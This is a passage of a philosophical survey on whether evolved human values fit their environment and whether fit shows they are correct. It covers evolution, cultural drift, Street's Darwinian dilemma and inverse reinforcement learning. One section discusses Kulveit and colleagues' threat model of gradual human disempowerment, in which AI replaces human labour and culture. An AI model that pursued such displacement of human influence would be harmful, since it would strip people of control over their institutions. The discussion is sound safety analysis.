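Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend this view of human evolution in online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A lot of people want kids* accepts that many people want children but denies that they want to spread their genes. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, whereas someone who wanted as many genetic offspring as possible would pay the sperm bank. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with different molecules and makes the child immune to every illness. They expect most parents would eventually accept it if it proved safe, because parents love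 the child, and the genes were only part of how the child came to exist.

*Human Values Are Contingent* argues that human kindness, too, could easily have been absent. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors predicted what others would do by imagining themselves in the same position. This worked because human brains are much alike, and as a side effect people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his foot. A species that was better at arithmetic before it began to live in large groups might instead have calculated relatedness and helped others strictly in proportion to it. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that concern for all human beings was bound to develop, because in the history of abolition it depended so much on the Christian belief that God made everyone.

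Kaj Sotala answered the standard argument in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths lets more of them reproduce, so the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies for every one in the parents' generation, while the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. The pale gene is fitter, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly he did so. In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark moths did better when soot blackened English trees, and pale ones did better again once the air was cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection gave people particular desires, such as those for sex and children, and that people still pursue them.

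Sotala also argues that people limited their families before modern times. Foragers who have to carry small children from camp to camp want fewer of them than farmers, who can put children to work. Some foragers have relied on infanticide. One study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded it after 54 of 141 births. In his view, people have always weighed children against other things they want, and modern conditions have only changed the balance.

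A commenter who posts as leogao accepted most of these facts but not the conclusion. Moths in polluted woods became dark because dark moths survived, whereas a breeder could choose either colour on a whim. So in the wild, it makes sense to say that selection favoured survival and reproduction all along. People may still have their old desires, but those desires now lead to far fewer births. Sotala agreed that a desire can persist after its effects on reproduction have changed. He objected only to the stronger claim that people's behaviour has completely diverged from what evolution selected.

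Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once the desires are separated from their effects. Sotala gives good reasons to think the desires have lasted. But if fit is judged by what helps a person's genes persist, the desire for sex fits less well than it used to. Infanticide among foragers doesn't contradict this, because a mother who abandoned one baby so that she could carry another safely may have raised more children in the end, unlike a couple who decide to have none.

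Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the case in places. They write that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, but the anthropologist Laura Betzig showed in *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986) that rulers of early states commonly kept large harems, as one would expect of men with ordinary desires and unusual power. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about universal concern is also doubtful. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial care for everyone about four centuries before Christ, so more than one history can lead to the idea. It is harder to say how widely the idea would have spread without a missionary religion.

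### Weaker selection between cultures

Robin Hanson doubts that competition explains industrial values, but he fears that weak competition will ruin them. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can correct the steering faster than the road bends. He argues that cultures likewise stay adaptive only if there are enough of them, and the bad ones fail fast enough, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and in the cultures themselves.

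Hanson argues that three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. If one of them adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, those cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and national elites have come to share something close to a single culture. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, activists win admiration by changing customs, and hardly any culture dies out. Hanson exempts technology and business, where one firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. He worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as the age at which respectable people marry. Low fertility is his main evidence that these norms have gone wrong.

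According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson relies on an analogy with biology, in which competition between species matters more than competition within them. He expects population and innovation to decline until groups such as the Amish, who double about every twenty years, take over. At that rate, today's 400,000 or so Amish would number about 13 billion in three centuries. Hanson points out that the early Christians grew as fast. But they grew largely by conversion, and the Amish can keep up their growth only if most of their children keep rejecting the culture around them.

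Soltis and his colleagues' estimate that cultural replacement took 500 years or more counts against Hanson's claim that failing cultures were replaced quickly in the past. The Marind-anim kept their ritual despite having many hostile neighbours. Hanson's claim that values are now converging is also questionable, because Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values had grown further apart since 1981. Hanson could answer that elites have converged even if whole populations haven't, but he would need evidence about elites.

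"Drift" may be the wrong word for what has happened to fertility. In biology it means random change, but fertility has fallen almost everywhere. If people have small families because they admire others who do, selection is still at work, but it favours values that are easy to copy over values that produce descendants. Hanson does allow for some predictable change, since he thinks wealth has let people return to foragers' habits, with more leisure and less religion. Dividing the world into separate cultures would do little about either cause if people in each culture still got rich and copied the successful.

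Hanson also argues that people should care whether their values fit their environment, because those who want their descendants to achieve anything must first make sure they have descendants. This reason applies only to people who care about their lineage far into the future. Others may prefer a shrinking but tolerant society to a growing but harsh one.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a different kind of selection, the pressure that has kept institutions useful to people. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so rulers had reason to educate their subjects and sometimes to give them the vote. Firms have needed employees and customers. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and household spending about 70%, so what the economy produces depends heavily on what people can do and what they want. Customs have depended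 on people too, because a custom that destroyed its community would usually disappear with it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence without a sudden takeover. If machines did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI companies and would lose little by ignoring citizens. Machines could also write and pass on stories and ideas, including ideas that were bad for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises this part of the argument in particular. Culture has so far been limited to forms that keep people alive and productive, and that limit would disappear once nobody's work was needed.

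Using one institution to repair another might fail. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs to machines, they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. The rulers of these states need less tax from the population and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

Researchers dispute whether oil income makes countries less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore protect people for a long time after a government stops needing their taxes, although every oil state so far has still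 needed human soldiers and officials.

Being needed has also failed to protect many people. Plantation owners needed slaves and treated them brutally. The need for labour seems to have helped workers mainly when they could leave, strike or rebel, so their bargaining power may matter more than their usefulness. This complicates the argument but offers little extra reassurance, since a person whose work a machine can do has little to gain by striking.

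The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that holds it back. People who expect to lose their livelihoods fight back by forming movements and changing laws, and they may do so well before machines can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they think competition between firms and between states would wear it down. In the past, English weavers failed to stop the power loom, but voters in several countries stopped the building of nuclear power stations. If Jedlička is right, opposition should grow as people lose influence, and it should slow the use of AI even where rival firms or countries press ahead.

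## Whether fit is evidence that values are correct

Nearly all parents think they have more reason to feed their own children than a stranger's. Parents who thought the opposite would have left fewer descendants, so this value fits human circumstances about as well as any value could. One argument for treating that fit as evidence that the parents are right is that people who were badly mistaken about what matters would have fared badly. Street (2006) drew almost the opposite conclusion in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, arguing that if some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, the influence of selection on people's values is a reason to doubt that people know which things those are.

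She was attacking *realism* about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or about what people ought to do, don't depend on anyone's attitudes. These attitudes include desires, approval, considered judgments and unreflective feelings that a situation calls for something. A realist can accept that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace. But the realist thinks that Hitler, given what he did value, was depraved and would have been even if everyone had admired him.

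### Luck or detection

Street's first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. She supports it by comparing common value judgments with their opposites. People in many cultures think that survival is worth pursuing and that someone who helps them deserves help in return. Hardly anyone thinks that being helped is a reason to harm the helper. We would expect this if selection had shaped values, because creatures that sought out danger and attacked their young would soon have died out. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

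Street thinks people's ancestors inherited simple tendencies, like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, and that culture and reflection later developed these into moral judgments. If people had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that other males have fathered, their considered moral views would probably have been very different. Darwin made a similar point with his example of hive-bees.

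*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on whether the evolutionary part of such arguments is sound. Many differences between societies, such as the one between rice and wheat farmers, do seem to come more from culture than from genes. But Street points out that any sufficiently thorough causal explanation of our values would raise the same problem. If ploughing explains why some people think men make better political leaders, it is natural to ask how ploughing could bear on whether that belief is true.

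Realists therefore have to say how the forces that shaped people's values are related to the independent truths. Suppose there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Likewise, most of the beliefs that selection influenced would probably be false.

A realist could answer that people can correct their values by reasoning about them. Street agrees that reasoning has changed morality a great deal, but she objects that people can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, together with the facts. Someone who decides that her dislike of foreigners is unfair is relying on her sense of fairness, which was also shaped by past environments. If people's starting judgments were mostly wrong, they would be using mistaken judgments to correct other mistaken judgments.

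If there is a relation, however, Street argues that the realist must say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect truths about value, because detecting them helped people survive and reproduce. She calls this the *tracking account*. The philosopher Derek Parfit had suggested something like it to her, comparing people's ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. Street prefers the *adaptive link account*, on which tendencies to value things spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses. A feeling of gratitude links a favour to returning it, much as a reflex links a hot surface to pulling one's hand away.

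### Two explanations of care for children

On the adaptive link account, a mother notices that her baby is hungry, feels that this is a reason to feed it, and does so. Babies with such mothers survive more often and inherit the tendency to feel as she does. Each of these steps would happen in the same way whether or not a baby's hunger really is a reason to feed it.

On the tracking account, it is true that parents ought to care for their children, and some of our ancestors could grasp this. As a result, they fed their children, who survived more often. This explanation includes everything in the other one and adds a moral truth and an ability to detect it.

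Street thinks that adding the claim that our ancestors detected moral truths makes the explanation worse. The explanation then assumes more, and it is unclear how detecting these truths would have helped. A lion could kill an ancestor who failed to notice it, but an independent moral truth can't hurt anyone. If a father didn't think he ought to feed his children, they would have starved whether or not he had a duty to feed them. The tracking account also leaves some common values unexplained, such as people's tendency to think that outsiders deserve less than members of their own group. The adaptive link account can explain this tendency by the benefits of helping relatives and people likely to return the help. A realist who thinks the tendency is mistaken can't say that people acquired it by detecting a truth.

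How much one can learn from parents' agreement depends on which account is correct. Suppose that someone, before considering what parents believe, thinks it is 50% likely that parents have special duties to their children. Suppose also that, if people can detect such duties, there is a 95% chance that parents would believe in them if they existed and a 20% chance if they didn't. Finding that parents do believe in them then raises the probability that the duties exist to about 83%. But if selection would have produced the belief with a probability of 95% either way, the probability that the duties exist stays at 50%, and parents' agreement is evidence neither for nor against them.

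The adaptive link account's simplicity may be less of an advantage than it seems. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* points out that a theory can also be simple by explaining more things in the same way. A realist can say that people detect truths both about what they should do and about what they should believe, whereas some antirealists need a different explanation for each. This helps realists only if detection is plausible in both cases. Believing what the evidence supports helps people find food and avoid lions, but Street asked realists to explain how detecting moral truths would benefit people.

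*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. If Artiga is right, realists can accept that selection shaped moral attitudes without giving up moral knowledge. The tracking view is easiest to defend if moral facts are ones that could have affected people's lives, such as whether a practice harms someone.

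The philosopher Andreas Mogensen made a different objection in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and the Proximate/Ultimate Distinction* (2015). The adaptive link account gives an ultimate explanation of why a belief is common, which needn't compete with a proximate explanation of why a particular mother holds it. She may understand that hunger hurts her baby and that its pain matters, and therefore believe that she should feed it. Selection could have made this thinking common without being part of it.

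Mogensen is right that an evolutionary explanation doesn't rule out moral insight, but that doesn't give us a reason to believe in it. If selection would have made mothers think their babies' pain mattered whether or not it did, moral realists still have to explain why the mothers arrived at a correct belief.

### Something that makes a belief both useful and true

Street says that a realist who wants to avoid luck has to accept the tracking account. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a class taught by Selim Berker, finds an ambiguity in this step. Evolution might have pushed people's beliefs towards the moral truth, but not *because* true beliefs were useful. This could happen if a third factor made a belief both useful and true.

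For example, feeding children keeps them alive, which left parents with more descendants, so selection led parents to think that feeding their children was good. If survival is good, the fact that feeding children keeps them alive also makes it good. The belief is then true, and not by accident, even though nobody had to detect its truth. Enoch (2010) offers an explanation of this kind in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. He thinks the most serious challenge for realists is to explain the correlation between people's beliefs and the independent truths, and he explains it as a pre-established harmony, like that of two clocks that agree because someone set them to the same time.

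Erik Wielenberg uses people's mental abilities as the third factor. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, he starts from the widely held view that if rights exist at all, anyone with certain abilities, such as reason, has rights. Those abilities probably evolved because they were useful. They also allow people to form beliefs about rights, so if rights exist, any creature able to believe that it has rights would be correct. This explanation works for the belief that one has rights, but it doesn't show that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's.

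Skarsaune bases the argument in *Darwin and Moral Realism* on pleasure and pain. Selection made people enjoy nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare, and people came to value what they enjoyed. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, selection both made these things good for people and led people to value them.

Skarsaune doesn't need to prove that pleasure is good, because he also considers what would follow if it weren't. In that case a headache would usually be no reason to take an aspirin, and nobody would have more reason to eat food they liked than food they disliked. A large share of people's ordinary value judgments would be false. Realists would have to accept this, but Skarsaune thinks that is no objection to realism, because those judgments would in fact be false.

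Skarsaune acknowledges that other evolved tendencies may have led people away from the truth, but he thinks these are weaker. Christian ethics rejects revenge, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders count for less. It is harder to reject the belief that starving or breaking a leg is bad.

His explanation accounts for less in the case of parents. If a father enjoys his daughter's company, time with her may be good for him. Feeding her is good for her because it stops her hunger. Neither fact shows that he owes her more than he owes the hungry girl next door. Many parents also look after a sick child at night without enjoying it, and think they are right to do so.

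Street had already argued that pain can't help the realist. She thinks a sensation counts as pain only if the person who has it is inclined to get rid of it, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel meant only that people's beliefs about what is good don't make it good, which allows value to depend on what people like and dislike. On that definition, someone in agony who believes her pain isn't bad is usually mistaken, even though it wouldn't be pain if she didn't mind it.

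A third factor may also not be enough to remove the coincidence. Harjit Bhogal argues in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?* (2023) that two things can have a common explanation and still match by coincidence. Suppose that on a hot day a shop sells 300 ice creams and a school sends 300 pupils home. The heat explains both numbers, but it doesn't explain why they are the same. Similarly, survival may explain both parents' belief that they should feed their children, through selection, and the fact that they should, through a moral principle. It would still be unclear why selection and the moral principle both favour survival.

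Realists needn't explain every evolved belief in the same way. In the class handout, Berker suggests that selection may have pushed people towards the truth about pain but away from the truth about incest, if incest isn't always wrong in itself. Other moral beliefs may be by-products of a general ability to reason. Street considers this possibility too, since nobody supposes that selection favoured an ability to do astrophysics. She replies that an ability to grasp moral truths would have to be as specialised as an eye, and that something so complex could hardly have arisen by accident. Her reply is weaker if people grasp moral truths through a general ability to reason, because they can also use that ability for astronomy and law.

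### Whether the reply is circular

Selection would have led people to believe that survival is good whether or not that was true. Street therefore calls third-factor explanations "trivially question-begging", according to *Applications in Metaethics*. She compares them to saying "I see six chairs, and there are six chairs, so my eyes are reliable", which gives no reason to trust one's eyes. A better argument is that objects can injure or feed an animal, so animals that saw them accurately tended to survive. This argument also relies on what people have observed, but Street thinks it still gives them some reason to trust their eyes.

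Berker disagrees about both comparisons. He thinks third-factor explanations are more like the explanation of how eyesight evolved, because they combine several specific claims. He also thinks the eyesight explanation gives no more reason for trust than the remark about chairs does. Suppose that someone finds a history book of unknown origin and halfway through reads that careful checkers destroyed all the inaccurate books of its kind. Even a very detailed passage to this effect would give her no reason to trust the book.

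Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, concludes that Street has two largely separate arguments. The first claims that natural selection had no suitable connection with the truth, and Berker thinks realists can answer it fairly easily. The second requires realists to justify their moral faculties without relying on them. Nobody can do this for perception or reasoning either, and evolution adds little to that old problem. Dogramaci (2022) likewise argues that, as far as philosophy can show, evolution is as likely to explain why people's moral beliefs are reliable as why their perceptions are. Katia Vavova argues that Street's reasoning leads to scepticism about everything, although *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* defends Street against her.

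Nobody can check all human faculties from outside, but people can check some of them against others. Someone who sees a step can feel it with her foot, and another person can measure its height. Moral beliefs are harder to check like this. Two people may agree about everything that will happen if a child starves and still disagree about whether it matters. It is therefore reasonable to trust eyesight more than moral intuition, even though any justification for either relies on some human faculty.

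This difference doesn't show that people's values are mistaken. A man whose doctor tells him that his medicine makes white walls look yellow can't check a wall's colour by looking at it again. But the doctor knows about the effect because other people have compared what such patients see with the wall's actual colour. Nobody has compared evolved values with independent moral truths and found that they differ. If people set aside every value that selection may have influenced, they will have no idea which moral beliefs are true, so they can't estimate how far selection has distorted their own.

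Third-factor explanations are circular in a similar way to the LessWrong claim that people had "generalized correctly" to human values. A realist who uses the evolved belief that survival is good to show that evolved beliefs are mostly true is also judging evolved beliefs by their own standard. But the LessWrong claim could not have turned out false, because any common behaviour would have counted as correct. A third-factor explanation would be false if survival weren't good, or if selection had favoured beliefs that didn't promote it.

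Researchers could in principle study the reward system independently of adults' values, but realists have no way to find out what is good without relying on someone's values. Realists who assume that survival is good can explain why people would come to believe it. This explanation shows that realism is consistent with what we know about evolution, but it gives someone who doubts that survival is good no reason to change her mind.

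### Truths that depend on attitudes

Street's own solution is to reject the idea that truths about value are independent of people's attitudes. She suggests *constructivism*, on which a person has a reason to do something if they would still judge that they had one after testing all their value judgments against one another and against the facts. Selection helped shape the attitudes people start with, and on this view truths about value depend on those attitudes. It is therefore no coincidence that the attitudes and the truths largely agree, even if the adaptive link account is correct.

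Constructivism still allows people to be mistaken about their reasons. A man who thinks outsiders deserve less help may care more deeply about fairness, and may realize on reflection that the two conflict. He would then have been wrong about his reasons even before he noticed the conflict. So constructivism doesn't make values and truths agree by definition in every case.

But the same agreement would have existed whatever people had come to value. If people had evolved like lions, a man who killed another man's children might have had good reason to, provided that his other values supported it on reflection. Constructivism explains why people are fairly reliable about value much as a club's control over its own rules explains why its members know them. It removes the coincidence by making facts about value depend on attitudes. On this view, any answer to whether evolution gave people better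 values than it gave lions also depends on some creature's attitudes.

In *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker uses the Roman emperor Caligula as an example. On Street's view, a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people above everything else would have decisive reason to torture them. Street has written an article arguing that this is less implausible than it sounds. Anyone who is more certain that such a Caligula would be wrong than of any premise in her argument can reasonably reject one of the premises.

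Constructivism also has trouble with judgments about other people. If a farmer who prizes obedience thinks that a forager in another country has reason to obey her elders, constructivism makes the truth of his judgment depend on her attitudes, not his. The history that gave him his values doesn't explain why he would be right about hers. Berker suggests that the farmer could find out what she values and use constructivism to work out her reasons, but he would have to know that constructivism is true. Berker thinks people can't know this without relying on intuitions that are as open to Street's doubts as anyone else's. Street replies that even an alien with completely different values could reach constructivism by reasoning. Berker doubts this because Street's case for constructivism depends partly on judgments about pain and about when people genuinely disagree.

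### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) defend a position between full vindication and complete scepticism. They suggest that moral truths are truths about which norms would help people cooperate, and keep cooperating, to their mutual benefit. These truths don't depend on anyone's opinion, just as a canal can run dry when farmers take water out of turn, even if they all believe it won't.

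This explains how detecting a moral truth could help someone. People choose partners with good reputations, and the most reliable way to get a good reputation is usually to deserve it. Someone who could tell which behaviour drove partners away would therefore have done better. As societies became more complicated, people could no longer settle every question about property or the division of work as it arose. They came to rely on shared expectations, resented those who broke them, and gradually turned the expectations into norms. If the norms that lasted were often the ones that made cooperation work, selection would have led people towards facts about cooperation, though not perfectly.

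Sterelny and Fraser think that only part of morality developed like this. Some norms may only coordinate people, as the steps of a dance do, and others may mark who belongs to the group. Such norms needn't correspond to any fact about what makes cooperation beneficial. They compare morality to traditional astronomy, which was useful in practice despite serious errors about what stars and planets were. They also point out that people can learn what morality is for without giving it up. On one evolutionary account, religion encourages cooperation only if people believe that gods are watching them, but farmers who take turns at the canal can know why they do it and still feel bound to.

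Some naturalists identify moral facts with a kind of ordinary fact, such as facts about what helps cooperation. Street can accept that selection made people good at noticing these facts and still ask how anyone knows that they are the moral ones. To defend the identification, naturalists have to rely on moral judgments, such as that theft and bullying are wrong. Selection has also influenced these judgments, so the original question applies to them.

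Cooperation can also serve bad ends. The Marind-anim had to cooperate to raid their neighbours, and a society can be stable because the people at the bottom have no way to leave. Sterelny and Fraser require that the benefits of cooperation be "appropriately distributed". If "appropriately" means fairly, their account needs a standard of fairness that doesn't come from facts about stability. If it means only that the distribution keeps people cooperating, a slave plantation with enough guards might meet the requirement. They could reply that cooperation under guard is expensive and fragile. That is often true, but it would make the wrongness of slavery depend on how expensive and fragile the arrangement is.

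Naturalists can choose other facts instead. Bloomfield develops a tracking account based on a *eudaimonist* view, which ties morality to living well. This view would count directly against slavery, since slaves rarely live well. But selection favours people who leave descendants, whether or not they live well. A couple with two children may live better than a couple with eight and still leave fewer grandchildren. So on this view, a value can lead people towards the moral facts but fit badly in the reproductive sense.

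### What fit would show about hierarchy

Suppose historians confirmed Ian Morris's claim that farming peoples came to approve of hierarchy because hierarchical societies did better than their neighbours. A realist who sees no relation between selection and moral truth would learn nothing from those societies' success about whether hierarchy was good. The realist would also have less reason to treat the farmers' widespread approval as evidence that hierarchy was good, since they would have come to approve of it whether or not it was.

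On a third-factor explanation, it matters how hierarchy helped. If kings stopped feuds and stored grain, so that fewer people died, then hierarchy succeeded partly because of something good about it. If kings succeeded by raising larger armies and killing their neighbours, the same degree of fit would be no evidence for hierarchy. Sterelny and Fraser would also want to know whether the people at the bottom gained from cooperating, and whether other arrangements could have fed as many people with less coercion. Both views therefore need evidence about the mechanism, not just a correlation between farming and hierarchy.

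On Street's view, whether farmers had reason to accept hierarchy depends on what they would have thought after reflection. Evidence about fit could matter because it might change their minds. A peasant who learned that respect for the king had spread mainly because it filled his army might stop respecting him. The king might learn the same thing and see nothing wrong with it. If each had thought the matter through consistently, both would be right about their own reasons, according to constructivism.

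## What behaviour can reveal about values

To judge whether a hunter's values fit his circumstances, or what he has reason to do on Street's view, an observer must first find out what he values. The main evidence is usually what he does. Suppose he has more meat than he can eat and no way to store it, so keeping the surplus is worth 0 to him. If he gives it to a neighbour, the neighbour gains 6 units and he later gets back help worth 3 units to him. He counts each unit of the neighbour's gain as *w* units of his own, so sharing is worth 3 + 6*w* to him. He will share whether he is purely selfish (*w* = 0) or counts the neighbour's gain at half the value of his own (*w* = 0.5), so the observer cannot tell which is true from seeing him share, however often he does it.

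Then the camp builds drying racks, and keeping the meat becomes worth 5. The hunter now shares only if 3 + 6*w* is greater than 5, so *w* must be greater than 1/3. The selfish man stops sharing and the other carries on, so their behaviour now puts a bound on the other man's *w*, which it could not do in the first environment. Better racks would narrow the range further. If the other man still shares when keeping is worth 5.7 but stops when it is worth 6.6, his *w* lies between 0.45 and 0.6. For the same reason, researchers would need several games to measure the *k* of homo moralis.

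These bounds depend on how well the observer knows what the hunter expects. If he believes he will get back 5.5 units instead of 3, he will keep sharing after the racks are up even if he is selfish, which is the old difficulty of telling values from beliefs. The bounds also depend on his patience, because the help comes later. If he counts later help at half its value, sharing is worth only 1.5 + 6*w*, and he will share once the racks are up only if *w* is above 0.58.

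### Different rewards, same behaviour

Computer scientists call the general problem *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic condition in 2000. They described a person's situation at any moment as a state, such as being in camp with meat, and his *policy* as the rule that gives the action he takes in each state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a reward function to make a policy the best available. For every action *a*,

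(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is a list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving between states when the person takes action *a*, and P_π is the same kind of table for when he follows his policy, π. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged, and the exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix.

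The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if he keeps to his policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares where his usual action leads with where action *a* would lead. The condition therefore means that he could not gain by switching to another action in any state.

If R is zero in every state, the expected total is also zero everywhere, so the condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0 and holds for every policy in every environment. A man who wants nothing has no reason to act differently. The condition is also weak for nonzero rewards. Suppose that sharing always leaves a hunter respected, hoarding always leaves him shunned, and he always shares. The condition then requires only that being respected is worth at least as much to him as being shunned, so rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do rewards of 100 and 99.

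*Reward shaping*, which Ng and two colleagues analysed in 1999, is another source of ambiguity. It assigns each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to a person's reward whenever he moves from *s* to a new state *s*′. What he gains by entering a state cancels what he loses by leaving it, so his lifetime total changes only by the potential of the state he started in, which his choices can't affect.

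For example, suppose γ is 0.9, carrying meat has a potential of 10, and everything else has a potential of 0. The hunter gets 9 extra units of pleasure from a kill and loses 10 when he hands the meat over one step later. Discounted to the moment of the kill, that loss is 9, so the two cancel. If he waits longer to hand it over, he loses 1 for each further step he carries it, and the discounted total is still zero. So a hunter who is proud of his kills and hates parting with them can behave exactly like one who feels neither pride nor reluctance. Drying racks would not help to tell them apart. Ng and his colleagues showed that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

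### What other environments add

Many other ambiguities disappear when an observer sees the same agent in a different environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like another square, *y*, and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls, which serve the same purpose as the drying racks, can show that it does like *y*. In one maze it goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, which also gives some idea of how much it likes each.

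Someone who could build any environment could measure an agent's reward for every state. She would first find the states the agent liked most and least by offering it choices between pairs. For each remaining state, she would offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the reward for staying is 70% of the way from the worst to the best. One environment can contain many such choices, so about twenty environments would be enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1%.

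This method recovers the reward up to a positive scale and an added constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behaviour in every environment as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and Amin and Singh regard the difference as a choice of units. They have to assume that the agent wants something, since zero reward everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, however many experiments are run. They also acknowledge that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. In their simulations of a 100-square maze with a highest reward of 10, the best single-maze method misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

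Mistakes can also be informative. Suppose the odds of a hunter sharing are e^(*d*/λ) to 1, where *d* is how much more sharing is worth to him than keeping, and λ measures how erratic he is. A selfish hunter with λ = 1 shares 95% of the time without racks. So does a generous but more erratic hunter with *w* = 0.5 and λ = 2. With racks, the selfish hunter shares 12% of the time and the generous one 62%. If the observer already knew how erratic each man was, she could tell them apart without the racks, because the generous hunter chooses keeping over sharing less often than an equally erratic selfish hunter would.

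Cao and colleagues study agents of this kind, who choose better actions more often but never exclusively. They show that observing one environment is not enough to identify the agent's rewards, even if the observer knows λ and exactly how often the agent takes each action. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so they provide only *n*(*k* − 1) independent facts, leaving *n* numbers undetermined. These are how much the agent values being in each state for the sake of what comes later. For example, a hunter who gives meat away may enjoy giving, or he may like the position it puts him in, and an observer who sees him in only one environment cannot tell how much each matters to him.

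Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same rewards can determine those rewards up to an added constant, if the agents live in sufficiently different environments or discount the future differently. The frequency of the agents' mistakes fixes the scale, because it shows how large the differences in reward are. However, if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating how often the agents take each action can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

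A difference in patience can even reveal reward shaping. Suppose the proud hunter had a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. He would still get 9 from a kill, but the later loss of 10 would count as only 5. He would gain 4 overall, so he would go on hunts that a man without his pride would refuse.

This works only if the observer knows how patient people are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens when the observer has to guess. In a simple test problem with two experts, the researchers tried different pairs of discount factors, which measure how much each expert values later rewards. For every pair, they found a reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour exactly, but about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. Where there was more behaviour to explain, only the true discount factors worked. So a researcher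 who compares patient and impatient people should measure their patience separately, for instance by asking them to choose between a small payment today and a larger one next month.

### When the odds change

Cao and colleagues assume that a reward depends only on a person's state and action, but people often care about what happens next too. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues let the reward also depend on what happens next, and find that this makes values much harder to infer.

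Suppose that 4% of hunting trips succeed. One man gets 25 units from a kill and nothing from a failed trip, so he expects 1 unit from each trip. Another enjoys a day's walk but hates killing. He gets 2 units from a failed trip and loses 23 when he has to kill something, so he also expects 1 unit. The two men will hunt equally often. If better weapons double the success rate to 8%, the first man expects 2 units from a trip and the second expects 0.

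Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour under the old odds sets no limit on what an agent might expect to gain from any action whose odds have changed. Skalse and Abate (2024) strengthen this result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that even if the odds change only slightly and in only one state, two reward functions that explain the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure of distance allows.

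These worst cases assume no limit on how strong people's feelings can be. Suppose the average trip had been worth 1 unit to the man who hates killing, and the weapons raised his success rate only from 4% to 4.1%. He would give up hunting only if a kill were at least 1,000 units worse for him than a failed trip. Hardly anyone feels that strongly about something he does every week. A researcher who assumes some limit on the strength of people's feelings can therefore predict their response to small changes fairly safely, but not to large ones.

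Skalse and Abate also show that if people make mistakes in the way the model assumes, every reward function that explains their behaviour in the old environment ranks all possible policies there in the same order. For most practical purposes, it doesn't matter which reward function is the true one until circumstances change. The economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem when he argued that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to how people will respond to a new government policy. Anyone who wants to know whether a value will outlast the conditions it fits has the same problem, because the evidence comes from those conditions.

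### Values that change with the environment

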